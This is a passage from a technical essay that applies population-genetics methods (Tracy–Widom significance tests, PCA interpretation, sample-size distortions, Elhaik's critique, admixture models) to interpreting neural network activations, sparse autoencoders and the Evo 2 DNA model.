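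They relied partly on a conjecture, because the available proof covered tables of complex numbers and only half of the result for ordinary ones. Their simulations support it. In one set, they generated two groups of 50 people with 1,600 SNPs, for which the threshold is 0.0025. They compared principal components with STRUCTURE, a program that fits an explicit model of ancestral populations. The table shows average p-values (geometric means) over 20 runs:

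| F_ST | Tracy–Widom test | First component against true groups | STRUCTURE against true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.000625 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.00125 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.0025 | 0.19 | 0.00006 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.000001 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

At the threshold, the first component often correlated with the true groups, but a researcher without labels usually could not have known this. Since STRUCTURE failed at about the same point, Patterson and colleagues suspect that no method can do much better with unlinked markers.

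The limit applies when researchers have to discover the groups. With labels, they can compare the groups directly and can in principle detect smaller differences. The same should hold in interpretability, where a probe trained on labelled examples might detect a property too weak to produce its own component.

### When the test finds too many

Linked SNPs are the main difficulty in practice. *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations* (2016) explains that they are correlated even in a population without structure, which violates the test's assumptions. Patterson and colleagues suggested predicting each SNP from the few before it and analysing only the residuals. In simulations with blocks of identical SNPs, the test fitted the theory very badly without this correction and well with it.

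Counting components is harder with whole-genome data. Xu, Liu and Yao (2021), in *An Eigenvalue Ratio Approach to Inferring Population Structure from Whole Genome Sequencing*, simulated 2,504 people from 26 populations with 7.9 million SNPs. They counted components as the number of large eigenvalues plus one, so the right answer was 26. When they used the actual number of SNPs instead of the effective number, the test returned more than 1,900 components with independent SNPs and more than 2,050 with linked ones. Using the effective number reduced the count for linked SNPs to between 29 and 34, which is much closer but still too high.

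Their own method uses the ratio of each eigenvalue to the one before it. This ratio is close to 1 among noise eigenvalues and lower where the signal ends. With linked SNPs, the method estimated 26 components in 85% of simulations and 27 in the rest.

*Study of large and highly stratified population datasets* (Limpiti, Intarapanich and colleagues, 2011) tested the Tracy–Widom distribution on samples of 10 to 200 people from a simulated population without structure. The distribution fitted well only for the sample of 70. This seems to contradict Patterson and colleagues' simulations, possibly because Limpiti and colleagues placed 500 SNPs on each simulated chromosome, so many were probably linked.

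They also divided 3,945 real people into ever smaller groups until a test found no more structure. The Tracy–Widom test produced 109 groups, and their own rule produced 49. They considered many of the extra groups spurious, although nobody knows the true number.

The test can find too many significant components even when the first one measures ancestry accurately. Patterson and colleagues applied it to African Americans, using markers chosen because their frequencies differ greatly between Africans and Europeans. The first component had a correlation of 0.995 with each person's estimated European ancestry, but the test also found dozens of significant components that they didn't believe had any genetic meaning. Perhaps because of such problems, many researchers keep the first ten components, a choice that *Clustering by genetic ancestry using genome-wide SNP data* calls somewhat arbitrary.

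### The assumptions applied to activations

Patterson and colleagues warn that a formal test of this kind makes little sense in many uses of principal components. It tests whether the true eigenvalues are all equal, which nobody would expect in most fields. Genetics is an exception because the eigenvalues should be equal under random mating when there is no structure. There is no comparable reason to expect equal eigenvalues in a trained network. None of these geneticists applied the test to a network, so how it would behave on activations is inferred from its formulas.

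Activation tables usually have more rows than columns, but the test can still be used. In *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)*, Frost, Li and Moore (2015) applied it to measurements of gene activity and noted that the two dimensions can be exchanged. Neurons then take the place of people, and tokens take the place of SNPs.

In genetics, the test requires people to be unrelated. Bryc and colleagues showed that hidden relatives distort the small eigenvalues in real data, and that removing the relatives helps while removing linked SNPs doesn't seem to. The equivalent requirement in a network is that neurons be uncorrelated, but neurons in the same layer are correlated because they all respond to the same input. With enough data, the test will detect every such correlation. If Bricken and colleagues' 8 billion activations of 512 neurons were independent, a direction would need only 0.025% more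 variance than the noise to cross the threshold. Nearly all 512 components would probably be significant, so the researchers would learn almost nothing from the test.

The activations aren't independent, either, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. In a table of pure noise with 1,000 columns and 10,000 independent rows, chance should produce eigenvalues up to about (1 + √0.1)², or 1.73. If the rows come in runs of ten identical copies, the table has only 1,000 independent observations, and chance can produce eigenvalues up to 4. A researcher who counted every token as an independent observation would set the cutoff at 1.73 and mistake many noise eigenvalues for signal.

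The effective number of markers corrects for this kind of repetition, and it becomes an effective number of tokens when the dimensions are exchanged. Researchers could also use the other genetic correction, predicting each activation from the previous ones and analysing the remainder. But that might remove the features they are looking for. A feature for French text, for example, stays active throughout a French passage, so much of its activation would be predictable from the previous token.

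Columns also need similar variances. If ten uncorrelated neurons have ten times the variance of the others, the test will find ten components, each little more than a single neuron. Dividing every column by its standard deviation solves this for neurons but creates a problem for SAE latents, most of which are rarely active. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, always with the same strength, its active value lies 100 standard deviations from the mean after the division. Xu and colleagues recommend dropping SNPs with a frequency below 1%, and a single copy of an allele at that frequency lies only 7 standard deviations from the mean. They also warn that tables of mostly zeros remain very challenging for their method.

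The theory holds only if extreme values are no more common than a bell curve would allow. Genotypes easily meet this condition, since nobody has more than two copies of an allele. Activations can violate it by a wide margin. In the layer that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction held about 99.9% of the variance. For a table with 1,000 eigenvalues and that share of variance in one direction, the formulas above give an effective number of tokens of about one. The statistic x is then close to zero, so even the dominant component fails the significance test, and the test stops before reaching the others. Removing that direction first, as Delisle and Tan did, would avoid this particular failure.

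### Random-matrix methods for language models

Several recent studies nevertheless compare networks with random tables. They rely mainly on the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spread of all of a random table's eigenvalues, not just the largest. If the noise has variance s², the eigenvalues of a large table with p columns and n rows lie between s²(1 − √(p/n))² and s²(1 + √(p/n))². *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) plots the upper limit alongside the eigenvalues of successive layers of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and treats eigenvalues between the limits as random noise.

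*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis (Ettori, 2026), uses the limit to compress networks one layer at a time. For each layer, the method collects the activations, keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the limit, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous version. It removed 81% of BERT-base's parameters, while average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%.

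These results show that the network could work without the discarded directions after retraining, but those directions may not have been noise in the original network. The limit depends on the noise variance s², which Ettori initially sets to a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance of size and accuracy, so the cut-off is partly tuned for good results.

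Ettori also calls the remaining directions "causal", as does *EigenShield* (2025), which filters the internal representations of models that handle images and text to protect them against manipulated inputs. Both methods select directions by their variance, without intervening on them to test their effects. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, a component with over 90% of the variance had little influence on a model's answers, which is a good reason not to equate variance with causal influence.

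*EigenTrack* (2025) applies the theory to a model as it generates text. As Ettori describes it, the system takes activations from several layers for the most recent tokens, typically 30, and computes the eigenvalues of that table. It measures, among other things, how far they depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small network uses these measurements to predict whether the model is making something up. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the system gave a fabricated answer a higher risk score than a sound one 89% of the time, compared with 87% for the best of four alternatives. Fabricated answers had eigenvalues closer to those of random data.

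Thirty consecutive tokens are far from independent, so closeness to the law can't show that the activations are noise. The monitor doesn't depend on this, because the small network learns from examples which patterns accompany errors. A bigger concern is that the researchers provoked fabrication by replacing half the questions with ones the accompanying text couldn't answer, so the monitor may have learned partly to recognise a mismatch between question and text.

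The theory may suit a network's weights better than its activations. Before training, the weights in a layer are usually independent random numbers, so the Marchenko–Pastur law describes them. An eigenvalue far outside the law's limits after training must therefore come from training. But training can also change directions whose eigenvalues stay within the limits.

### Building a null from the data

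Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by making random tables from the real one. The simplest way is to shuffle each column separately. This keeps every column's variance, zeros and extreme values, but breaks its relationship with the other columns. They then repeat this a few hundred times and keep the components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

Simple shuffling also destroys any relationship between neighbouring entries. In genetics, it removes linkage along with population structure, so even an unstructured population would seem to have significant components. A block permutation divides the genome into stretches and shuffles people separately for each stretch, which preserves the linkage within it. Xu and colleagues mention a test of this kind by Zhou and colleagues (2018), but consider it too slow for large sequencing datasets.

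For activations, one could shift each neuron's values along the text by a different random distance, wrapping around at the end. This would preserve most of the similarity between neighbouring tokens while breaking the alignment between neurons. Computing time would be less of an obstacle than in genetics, because a layer has thousands of neurons, while a sequenced genome has millions of SNPs. However, this would still test whether neurons are correlated, which is already known.

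A more useful null depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out which components come from training, one could run the same text through a copy of the network with random weights. To find out whether an SAE has found more than correlations between neurons, one could train a second SAE on random Gaussian data with the same correlations. The real and random data would have nearly identical eigenvalues, so comparing them wouldn't help determine the number of components. But if the second SAE's latents scored just as well on the chosen measure, the first SAE's score would be no evidence that it had found real features.

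## What a principal component does and does not show

A component that passes the significance test reflects more than chance, but the test can't identify its cause. Geneticists have argued about causes since the late 1970s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began to interpret components as traces of ancient migrations. Much of the argument concerns how principal component analysis (PCA) behaves on any table of data, so it is also relevant to a model's activations.

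### What the positions measure

McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that the average coalescence times between all pairs of chromosomes in a sample determine each chromosome's expected position on a component. The coalescence time of two chromosomes at a given place in the genome is the time since their most recent common ancestor there. It varies along the genome because recombination gives different stretches different family trees.

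The link is mutation. Suppose each SNP comes from a single mutation. Two chromosomes both carry the new letter only if the mutation arose in an ancestor of both, after the common ancestor of the whole sample. The more recently the two lineages separated, the more time there was for such mutations, and the more of them the chromosomes share. After subtracting each SNP's average, the expected similarity between chromosomes i and j is

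Mᵢⱼ = (t̄ᵢ + t̄ⱼ − tᵢⱼ − t̄) / T

Here tᵢⱼ is the average coalescence time of i and j, t̄ᵢ is i's average with everyone in the sample, t̄ is the average over all pairs, and T is the tree's total branch length. PCA works from this matrix, so population history affects the expected result only through these times.

Very different histories can give the same average coalescence times. Suppose a population of 10,000 chromosomes split into two populations of that size 1,000 generations ago, and the two have had no contact since. The average coalescence time is 10,000 generations for pairs from the same population and 11,000 for pairs from different populations. Now suppose there have always been two populations of 5,000 chromosomes each, and in every generation one chromosome in 2,000 comes from the other population. The averages are again 10,000 and 11,000. The components therefore can't show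 whether the populations separated once or have exchanged migrants all along. With equal samples, F_ST and the first component's share of the variance are both about 5% in either case.

Both mixed and unmixed populations can lie between two groups on a principal component, although people often take this position as a sign of mixed ancestry. Someone with 30% of their ancestry from population A and 70% from B should lie 70% of the way from A to B. But if A and B alone define the component, an unmixed population that branched off from A after the split from B will also lie between them. The component can also miss real mixing. McVean simulated 1,000 people descended from two populations and let them mate at random. After 15 generations, the first component no longer tracked anyone's ancestry, even though stretches of the genome from the two sources were still clear after 50 generations.

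### Waves without a migration

Cavalli-Sforza's maps showed gradients and waves across whole continents. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, found that such patterns arise when people simply resemble their neighbours more than they resemble people further away.

Take five equally spaced villages along a road, where the similarity between two villages depends only on the distance between them. The components then have approximately these scores:

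| Component | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Village 4 | Village 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.59 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.59 |

The first component is a gradient from one end of the road to the other. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first while still giving neighbours similar scores, and the smoothest way to do this is to give both ends scores of one sign and the middle scores of the opposite sign. Each later component adds another half-wave. The components are cosine curves, and plotting the second against the first gives a horseshoe. On a square map, the first two components are usually gradients at right angles, and the next two are shaped like a saddle and a mound. The JPEG image format uses the same set of waves to compress pictures, because neighbouring pixels also tend to be alike.

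Novembre and Stephens simulated a chain of 100 populations that exchanged migrants with their neighbours at a constant rate. Patterson and colleagues' test found 12 significant components, out of a possible 49, in a sample of 50 people and 1,000 SNPs. Reading each component as a separate event would have implied 12 events, but the simulation contained none. In ten simulations on a square map, the first component was always a gradient. Its direction varied, but the maps of the first two components were roughly the same in about 10 of the 45 pairs of simulations. Two independent datasets could therefore show gradients in the same direction by coincidence.

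The pattern also occurs in wild animals. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The populations at the two ends of the ring meet in Siberia but don't interbreed, so the habitat is effectively a line. Using 62 genetic markers, Novembre and Stephens found that the first component followed a bird's position along the line and the second followed its distance from the middle. The third had no clear relation to geography, probably because the dataset was small.

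A gradient or a wave is poor evidence of a migration, since it would probably appear without one, but this doesn't rule migrations out. Even when a migration did happen, a gradient can mislead about its direction. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes simulations by François and colleagues of early farmers spreading across Europe, in which the main gradient often ran at right angles to the farmers' movement.

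Waves can also hide a real boundary. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) simulated two chains of 50 populations with a barrier between them. Even after a long separation, the first two components formed a horseshoe, and the only sign of the barrier was a break in the middle of the first component. Their correction assumes that similarity fades with distance at a chosen rate and removes that effect before computing the components. With the correction, the simulated populations formed two clusters. On 418 people from 27 Asian populations, ordinary PCA showed a continuum, while the corrected version showed separate Central Asian and East Asian clusters. However, Frichot and colleagues chose the rate that best separated predefined groups, so the division isn't independent evidence of a boundary.

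### Random walks and training paths

The same waves appear in neural networks. To visualise training, researchers sometimes record all of a network's weights at regular intervals and apply PCA to a table with one row for each recording. The first two components often hold most of the variance, so training can seem to follow a simple path. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) compares such paths with a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. Its derivation builds on work by Moore and Ahmed on the evolution of influenza.

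For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, they proved that component k holds this share of the variance:

6 / (π²k²)

The first component accounts for 61% of the walk's variance, the second for 15%, and the first 12 together for about 95%. The walk's position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). This is the same wave as in the villages, and it appears for the same reason, since moments close together in time have similar positions.

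Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the path of the weights strongly resembled a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more of the variance than it would in a random walk, which suggests that the weights also drifted in a consistent direction. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore no evidence of a simple path, though an unusually dominant first component may be informative.

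Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied weights, not activations, and didn't discuss population genetics. But their argument should apply to activations whenever the rows have a natural order and nearby rows are alike, as with tokens in a passage. Token activations stay within a limited range, unlike a random walk, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a walk pulled towards the centre also produces waves in its principal components. A stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly across the components.

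Prompts can have an order too. Suppose a model is given one prompt for each year of the twentieth century, and the similarity between two activations depends only on the gap between the years. The second component would separate the middle of the century from both ends. This would follow from neighbouring years being alike, so it wouldn't by itself show that the model has a feature for mid-century dates. The months of the year form a cycle, so if similarity depended only on the gap between months, the components would arrange them in a circle. The circle would correctly describe which months are similar, but showing that the network computes anything with it would take an intervention.

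### How sample sizes move the axes

Components also depend on how many rows come from each group. In McVean's two-population model, a sample of 80 chromosomes from A and 20 from B puts A four times closer to the centre of the plot than B. The distance between the groups stays the same, so it would be a mistake to read meaning into where the centre falls.

With three groups, the apparent relations between them can change with the sample sizes. Suppose A, B and C all differ equally from each other. If a sample has 45 people from A, 45 from B and 10 from C, the first component puts A and B at opposite ends and C exactly halfway between them, as though C were a mixture of the two. If it has 10 people from A and 45 from each of the others, A looks like the mixture. The second component separates the smallest group from the other two, which corrects the impression if the reader looks at that component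 as well.

McVean found similar distortions with nine populations on a grid. The first two components reproduced the grid when sample sizes were equal but distorted it when they were unequal. The effect also occurs in real data. *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics* reports that uneven sampling of this bird exaggerated how different the well-sampled, inbred populations were.

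In *Effects of Sample Selection Bias on the Accuracy of Population Structure*, Shringarpure and Xing (2014) measured how the choice of sample affects estimates of individual ancestry. They simulated 800 people with a mixture of northern European and Yoruba ancestry, then drew samples with different numbers of mixed and unmixed people. Estimates were noticeably less accurate when the sample had many mixed people and few unmixed people from either source. Their results for PCA were erratic, probably because some samples included the same person more than once.

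They also proposed correcting for this by resampling the data so that a person's chance of inclusion is inversely proportional to how heavily the study sampled that person's group. *The Peruvian genome project* applied a similar idea to PCA itself, giving people from small groups more weight. McVean thought the only way to avoid the problem was to take equal numbers from each population.

### Elhaik's critique

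In *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, Elhaik (2022) argued that the problem undermines much of the field. To test PCA on data with a known structure, Elhaik treated colours as populations and their red, green and blue values as three SNPs, so Red was (1, 0, 0) and Black was (0, 0, 0). With equal samples of Red, Green, Blue and Black, the first two components explained 88% of the variance but placed Black in the middle of the other three, as if it were a mixture of them. Black's distance from each of the other colours shrank from 1 in the original data to 0.82 in the two-component plot.

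Elhaik then varied the sample sizes and found that Black could appear closest to any of the three colours. Real genotypes behaved similarly. An earlier study by Reich and colleagues had used PCA, along with other methods, to argue that Indians descend from two ancestral populations. Elhaik reproduced their plot, then made Indians resemble three other groups in turn by changing how many people from each group the analysis included:

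| Group in question | Comparison groups | Appears closest to |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Black | 10 Red, 10 Green, 5 Blue | Blue |
| 200 Black | 10 Red, 200 Green, 50 Blue | Red |
| 300 Black | 300 Red, 200 Green, 300 Blue | Green |
| 2,000 Black | 1,000 Red, 2,000 Green, 300 Blue | Blue |
| 321 Indians | 400 Africans, 40 Europeans, 100 East Asians | Europeans |
| 321 Indians | 477 Africans, 253 Europeans, 23 East Asians | East Asians |
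| 320 Indians | 25 Africans, 220 Europeans, 490 East Asians | Africans |

In every row, the closest match is the comparison group with the fewest samples. A plot of the first two components shows only the two directions with the most variance. A small group contributes little variance, so the plot often leaves out the direction that distinguishes it. The group then appears near the centre of the plot, close to whatever else is there.

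Picking the plot that explains the most variance wouldn't have helped, because the first two components explained less than 8% in Elhaik's version of the original Indian plot but 8–14% in four of the five alternatives. Elhaik also made Ashkenazi Jews overlap with Turks, Iberians or Finns by changing the comparison groups, and argued that published claims about their origins were equally fragile. Elhaik concluded that the right inputs can produce almost any arrangement, that one could reasonably call PCA output meaningless, and that 32,000 to 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation.

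*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the colour model to separate two steps that Elhaik's plots combine. PCA first rotates the data onto uncorrelated axes, and then the researcher discards some of them. The rotation loses no information, so the distortion comes from discarding an axis that mattered. In the colour example, that axis is the third component, which separates Black from the three colours. Including it restores all the distances exactly.

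Other geneticists had already made much of the substantive criticism. McVean had explained the effect of sample sizes 13 years earlier. *A cautionary note on the use of unsupervised machine learning algorithms*, a study of malaria parasites, repeated the warnings about uneven sampling and multiple histories. *Genetic similarity and genetic ancestry groups* (2022), which appeared a month before Elhaik's article, argues that population-genetic methods measure how similar people are, and that geneticists should describe their samples in terms of similarity instead of assigning people to ancestry groups.

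Elhaik's experiments are good evidence against inferring origins from a single plot of two components. They don't show that PCA output is meaningless, because the distortions follow a known rule and researchers can check for them. The figure of 32,000 to 216,000 papers includes any that used such plots, even if their conclusions didn't depend on them. Reich and colleagues' argument about India, for example, also rested on other analyses.

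van Waaij, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of population structure inferred by principal component analysis*, provide one such check. Their method predicts everyone's genotypes from the chosen components, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains between people. Some correlation is inevitable even when the components capture all the structure. Among n people from one uniform population, for instance, it should be −1/(n − 1). The method therefore subtracts the correlation expected from chance inheritance, and anything left over identifies people whom the components describe badly.

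### Choosing the prompts

None of these geneticists discusses prompts, but sample size affects the principal components of a network's activations in the same way. Suppose two kinds of text have average activations a distance d apart, and a fraction x of the rows comes from one of them. This difference contributes x(1 − x)d² to the variance. If half the rows are French and half are English, that is 0.25d². If only 1% are French, it is about 0.01d², so the languages would have to be about five times as far apart to contribute as much. A dataset made almost entirely of English text might therefore have no leading component for French, even if the network's activations separate the two languages clearly.

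The triangle example also applies to interpretability. A researcher with many English and Chinese prompts but only a few Arabic ones might find Arabic halfway between the other two and conclude that the network represents it as a blend of the two. Collecting more Arabic prompts could move it to a corner of the triangle.

Balancing the prompts is hard. A geneticist can at least ask whether a sample matches some real population, but the right mixture of prompts depends on whether the purpose is to describe the training data, what users typically send, or one particular task. Prompts balanced by language may still be unbalanced by topic, length, or a category nobody has thought of.

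Researchers can write new prompts more easily than they can collect new genomes, so they can repeat the analysis with several different mixtures of prompts and trust only the relations that persist. They can also find the components on a balanced set, such as translations of the same sentences, and then place other prompts on those fixed axes. Van Waaij and colleagues' check is harder to apply to activations because it estimates chance variation from the share of SNPs at which a person has exactly one copy of the counted allele, and activations have no equivalent.

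### Testing the idea on Evo 2

It is hard to tell whether a pattern in a language model's activations is right, because nobody knows the true relationships between most of the things the model represents. Evo 2, a network that the Arc Institute trained on over 9 trillion letters of DNA and RNA to predict the next letter, allows a better test. If each row of activations represents a species, researchers can compare the distances between rows with an evolutionary tree that biologists built without the network.

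The interpretability company Goodfire did this in August 2025 with more than 2,400 species of bacteria. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a small replication, describes the method:

1. Sample stretches of 4,000 letters that together cover about 5% of a species' genome.
2. Run each stretch through Evo 2 and record the activations at layer 24 of 32.
3. Average them over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, where the network has enough context, and then over all the stretches. This gives one point per species.
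4. Link each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between their activations.
5. Measure the distance between two species as the shortest path through these links.

The last two steps follow the curved surface on which the points seem to lie, because angles alone would understate large distances. Suppose the similarity between two species (the cosine of the angle between them) falls by 10% with every step of evolutionary distance. One step then gives an angle of 26°, ten steps give 70°, and twenty give only 83°. Adding up short distances along the surface makes twenty steps twice as long as ten. The horseshoe also arises because similarity fades with distance, so we should expect a curved surface wherever this happens.

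Goodfire also trained a linear projection of the activations so that the angles within it would match distances on the tree. The replication team had four and a half days, one GPU and 2,458 species. They got much weaker correlations with the tree:

| Distance between species | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Along the surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| In the trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

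The last row understates the gap because the replication tested its projection on the same species used to train it, which should have made the replication's result look better. Goodfire tested its projection on branches of the tree that it had left out of training.

Sample composition may be partly responsible. The replication team took its species from three data files without trying to cover the tree evenly. In sparse parts of the tree, a species' 27 nearest neighbours may be distant relatives, which makes the paths unreliable. The team also had to guess several details that Goodfire hadn't published. They concluded that they had reproduced the finding in outline, and their results support some relationship between the activations and the tree.

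The cause of that relationship is less clear. Species differ in DNA composition, such as the proportion of Gs and Cs and the frequencies of short strings of letters, and related species tend to have similar compositions. Tracking composition would help a network predict DNA. Averaging over many stretches of a genome removes much of the detail about individual genes but preserves composition well. The activations could therefore match the tree even if the network represented nothing about ancestry.

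Evo 2 may also have had help from labels in part of its training data that give each organism's place in the taxonomy. The replication team kept these labels out of the text they analysed, but the network could already have learned to associate them with particular kinds of DNA. Like any probe, the trained projection can find information in the network but can't show that the network uses it.

Networks trained on proteins have done worse. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, found that existing protein models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they predicted missing parts of a sequence well. A model they trained directly on 3,000 trees beat the next best by 13% at reconstructing trees. A single protein carries much less information about a species' overall DNA composition than a sample of its genome does, so this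 contrast fits the composition explanation. But the models and tests differ in too many other ways for the contrast to confirm it.

A direct test would be to repeat Goodfire's analysis on a table of short-string frequencies, without a network. If the frequencies matched the tree as well as the activations do, composition would be enough to explain the activations' match. A stricter test would be to build a tree from the activations and compare its branching order with that of the known tree. The 2,458 species form about three million pairs, and a few deep splits between large groups could produce a good correlation across those pairs even if the finer branches were wrong.

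## Admixture models and sparse dictionaries

Admixture models assume that each person inherited their genome from a few ancestral populations, and they estimate how much came from each. Principal component analysis makes no assumption about how the data arose, which is one reason geneticists argue over what the components mean.

### The STRUCTURE model

Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly (2000), in *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data*, introduced the best-known model of this kind, along with the STRUCTURE program. The model has K ancestral populations, each with its own allele frequency at every SNP. It generates a person's genotypes in three steps:

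1. Draw the person's admixture proportions, which are K fractions that sum to one.
2. For each of the person's two alleles at each SNP, pick a population at random, using the fractions as probabilities.
3. Draw the allele itself according to its frequency in that population.

Take someone with 70% of their ancestry from one population and 30% from another, and a SNP where the counted allele has a frequency of 0.9 in the first population and 0.2 in the second. Each of the person's two alleles is the counted one with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The expected number of copies is twice that, or 1.38. With fractions q₁ to q_K and frequencies p₁ to p_K, the general formula is

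expected copies = 2(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_Kp_K)

The actual count is still 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 9.6%, 42.8% and 47.6% in this example.

The program is given only the genotypes, so it has to estimate the fractions and the frequencies together. It first uses its current estimates to work out which population each allele probably came from. In the example, a copy of the counted allele has a 0.63/0.69, or 91%, probability of coming from the first population, and a copy of the other allele has a 0.07/0.31, or 23%, probability. The program then re-estimates the fractions and frequencies, treating these origins as known, and repeats both steps. STRUCTURE makes random draws at each step, so its results also show how uncertain the estimates are. ADMIXTURE, a later and much faster program, looks for the single set of fractions and frequencies that makes the observed genotypes most likely.

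This works because the model assumes SNPs are independent within each ancestral population. Any correlation between SNPs must then come from differences between populations, which is the same information Edwards used to sort people into groups without labels.

*Fast and accurate population admixture inference from genotype data* (Wang, 2022) gives the number of parameters an admixture program must estimate as (K − 1)N + KL, for N people, L SNPs and K populations. With 1,000 people, 100,000 SNPs and five populations, the program must estimate 504,000 parameters from 100 million genotypes.

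### One factorization, different constraints

In *Analysis of Population Structure*, Engelhardt and Stephens (2010) showed that admixture models and PCA are closely related. Both approximate each person's genotypes as a weighted sum of the same K factors, where each factor has a number for every SNP and each person has their own weights. The methods differ in the constraints they place on the weights and factors. Engelhardt and Stephens also proposed a third method, sparse factor analysis, which tries to describe each person with as few factors as possible.

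SAEs fit the same scheme, although Engelhardt and Stephens don't discuss neural networks. Bricken and colleagues describe their decomposition of activations as "just a linear matrix factorization", and the last row of this table adds it to the other three:

| Method | Weights | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated between factors | At right angles, with a length of one |
| Admixture model | Not negative, and sum to one for each person | Twice the allele frequencies, so between 0 and 2 |
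| Sparse factor analysis | Close to zero where the data allow, but may be negative | Fixed variance, otherwise free |
| SAE | Not negative, and mostly zero for each activation | Length of one, otherwise free |

The constraints matter because many pairs of tables have the same product. In the example above, one could replace the two populations' frequencies, 0.9 and 0.2, with their average, 0.55, and half their difference, 0.35. The person with 70% and 30% ancestry then has a weight of 1 on the average and 0.4 on the half-difference, and 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.35 is again 0.69. No genotype data could distinguish the two descriptions. The first uses populations, as in an admixture model, and the second uses an average and a contrast, as in PCA.

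Engelhardt and Stephens compared the three genetic methods on real people from three continents, and on simulated populations that exchanged migrants with their neighbours along a line or across a square. These are the factors that each method found:

| Data | PCA | Admixture model | Sparse factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africans, Europeans and East Asians | Overall average and two contrasts | One factor per group | One factor per group |
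| Line | Average and one gradient | The two ends | The two ends |
| Square | Average and two gradients | The four corners | Three gradients |

On the three continental groups, all the methods made essentially the same predictions, but the factors from the admixture model and sparse factor analysis were easier to interpret. Removing half the African individuals barely changed the results of these two methods but changed the PCA results more, because it shifted the overall average, which every later component depends on.

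PCA did better on the continuous data, where its gradients matched the map. The admixture model's weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so it can only describe places that lie between its factors. It therefore needed four factors for the square, one at each corner. It also exaggerated the differences between places. On the line, it assigned people in the outer thirds almost all their ancestry from the nearer end, as though only the middle third were mixed.

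Sparse factor analysis was the most flexible of the three. It reproduced the PCA results on the line and the square when it was given a separate term for the average. In a simulation with two unconnected square habitats, it used three factors for each habitat. People from one habitat had weights near zero on the other habitat's factors. PCA spread both habitats across most of its components.

An SAE is most like sparse factor analysis, but it can't use negative weights. It therefore needs at least two latents to represent a gradient, one for each direction away from its offset b, and it may use many more. When Engelhardt and Stephens allowed more factors on the line, the sparse and admixture methods divided it into shorter stretches, one per factor. An SAE with a large dictionary might split a smoothly varying property in the same way, such as the year a text refers to. A researcher would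 then find one latent for the 1920s and another for the 1930s, even if the network had no such categories.

### From ancestry to topics

Topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents, also connect STRUCTURE to SAEs. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. LDA models a document the way STRUCTURE models a person. It draws a mix of topics for the document, picks a topic for each word according to that mix, and then draws the word from that topic's word probabilities. Topics correspond to ancestral populations and words to alleles. The main difference is that a population in STRUCTURE has separate allele frequencies for each SNP, whereas a topic in LDA has the same word probabilities at every position in a document.

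*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) adapts LDA to vectors and derives the SAE's training objective from the adapted model. The paper doesn't mention genetics, so the connection to STRUCTURE depends on STRUCTURE's resemblance to LDA.

In their model, each vector x is a sum of many contributions. The model first draws the shares θ₁ to θ_K of K topics, which sum to one, and then the number of contributions, which averages ρ. For each contribution, it picks a topic according to the shares, a direction close to that topic's main direction dₖ, and a strength. The strengths follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers with two parameters, a shape and a rate. Finally, the model adds random noise with variance σ². The derivation then runs as follows:

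1. Let the contributions become more and more numerous and weaker and weaker, so that their total stays finite. The total strength fₖ of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ and rate β, where κ is the limit of ρ times the shape for a single contribution.
2. Let all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. The vector becomes f₁d₁ + … + f_Kd_K plus noise, which is the SAE's decoder without its offset.
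3. Assume that the topics' totals are independent once the shares are known. The overall strength s = f₁ + … + f_K then follows a gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β, and doesn't depend on how the topics divide it.
4. Assume that κ is large. The topics then divide the strength almost exactly according to their shares, so fₖ = sθₖ.
5. Given a vector x, find the most probable values of s and the shares. This means minimising

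‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + (1 − α₁) log θ₁ + … + (1 − α_K) log θ_K

Here α₁ to α_K determine which mixes of topics are likely.

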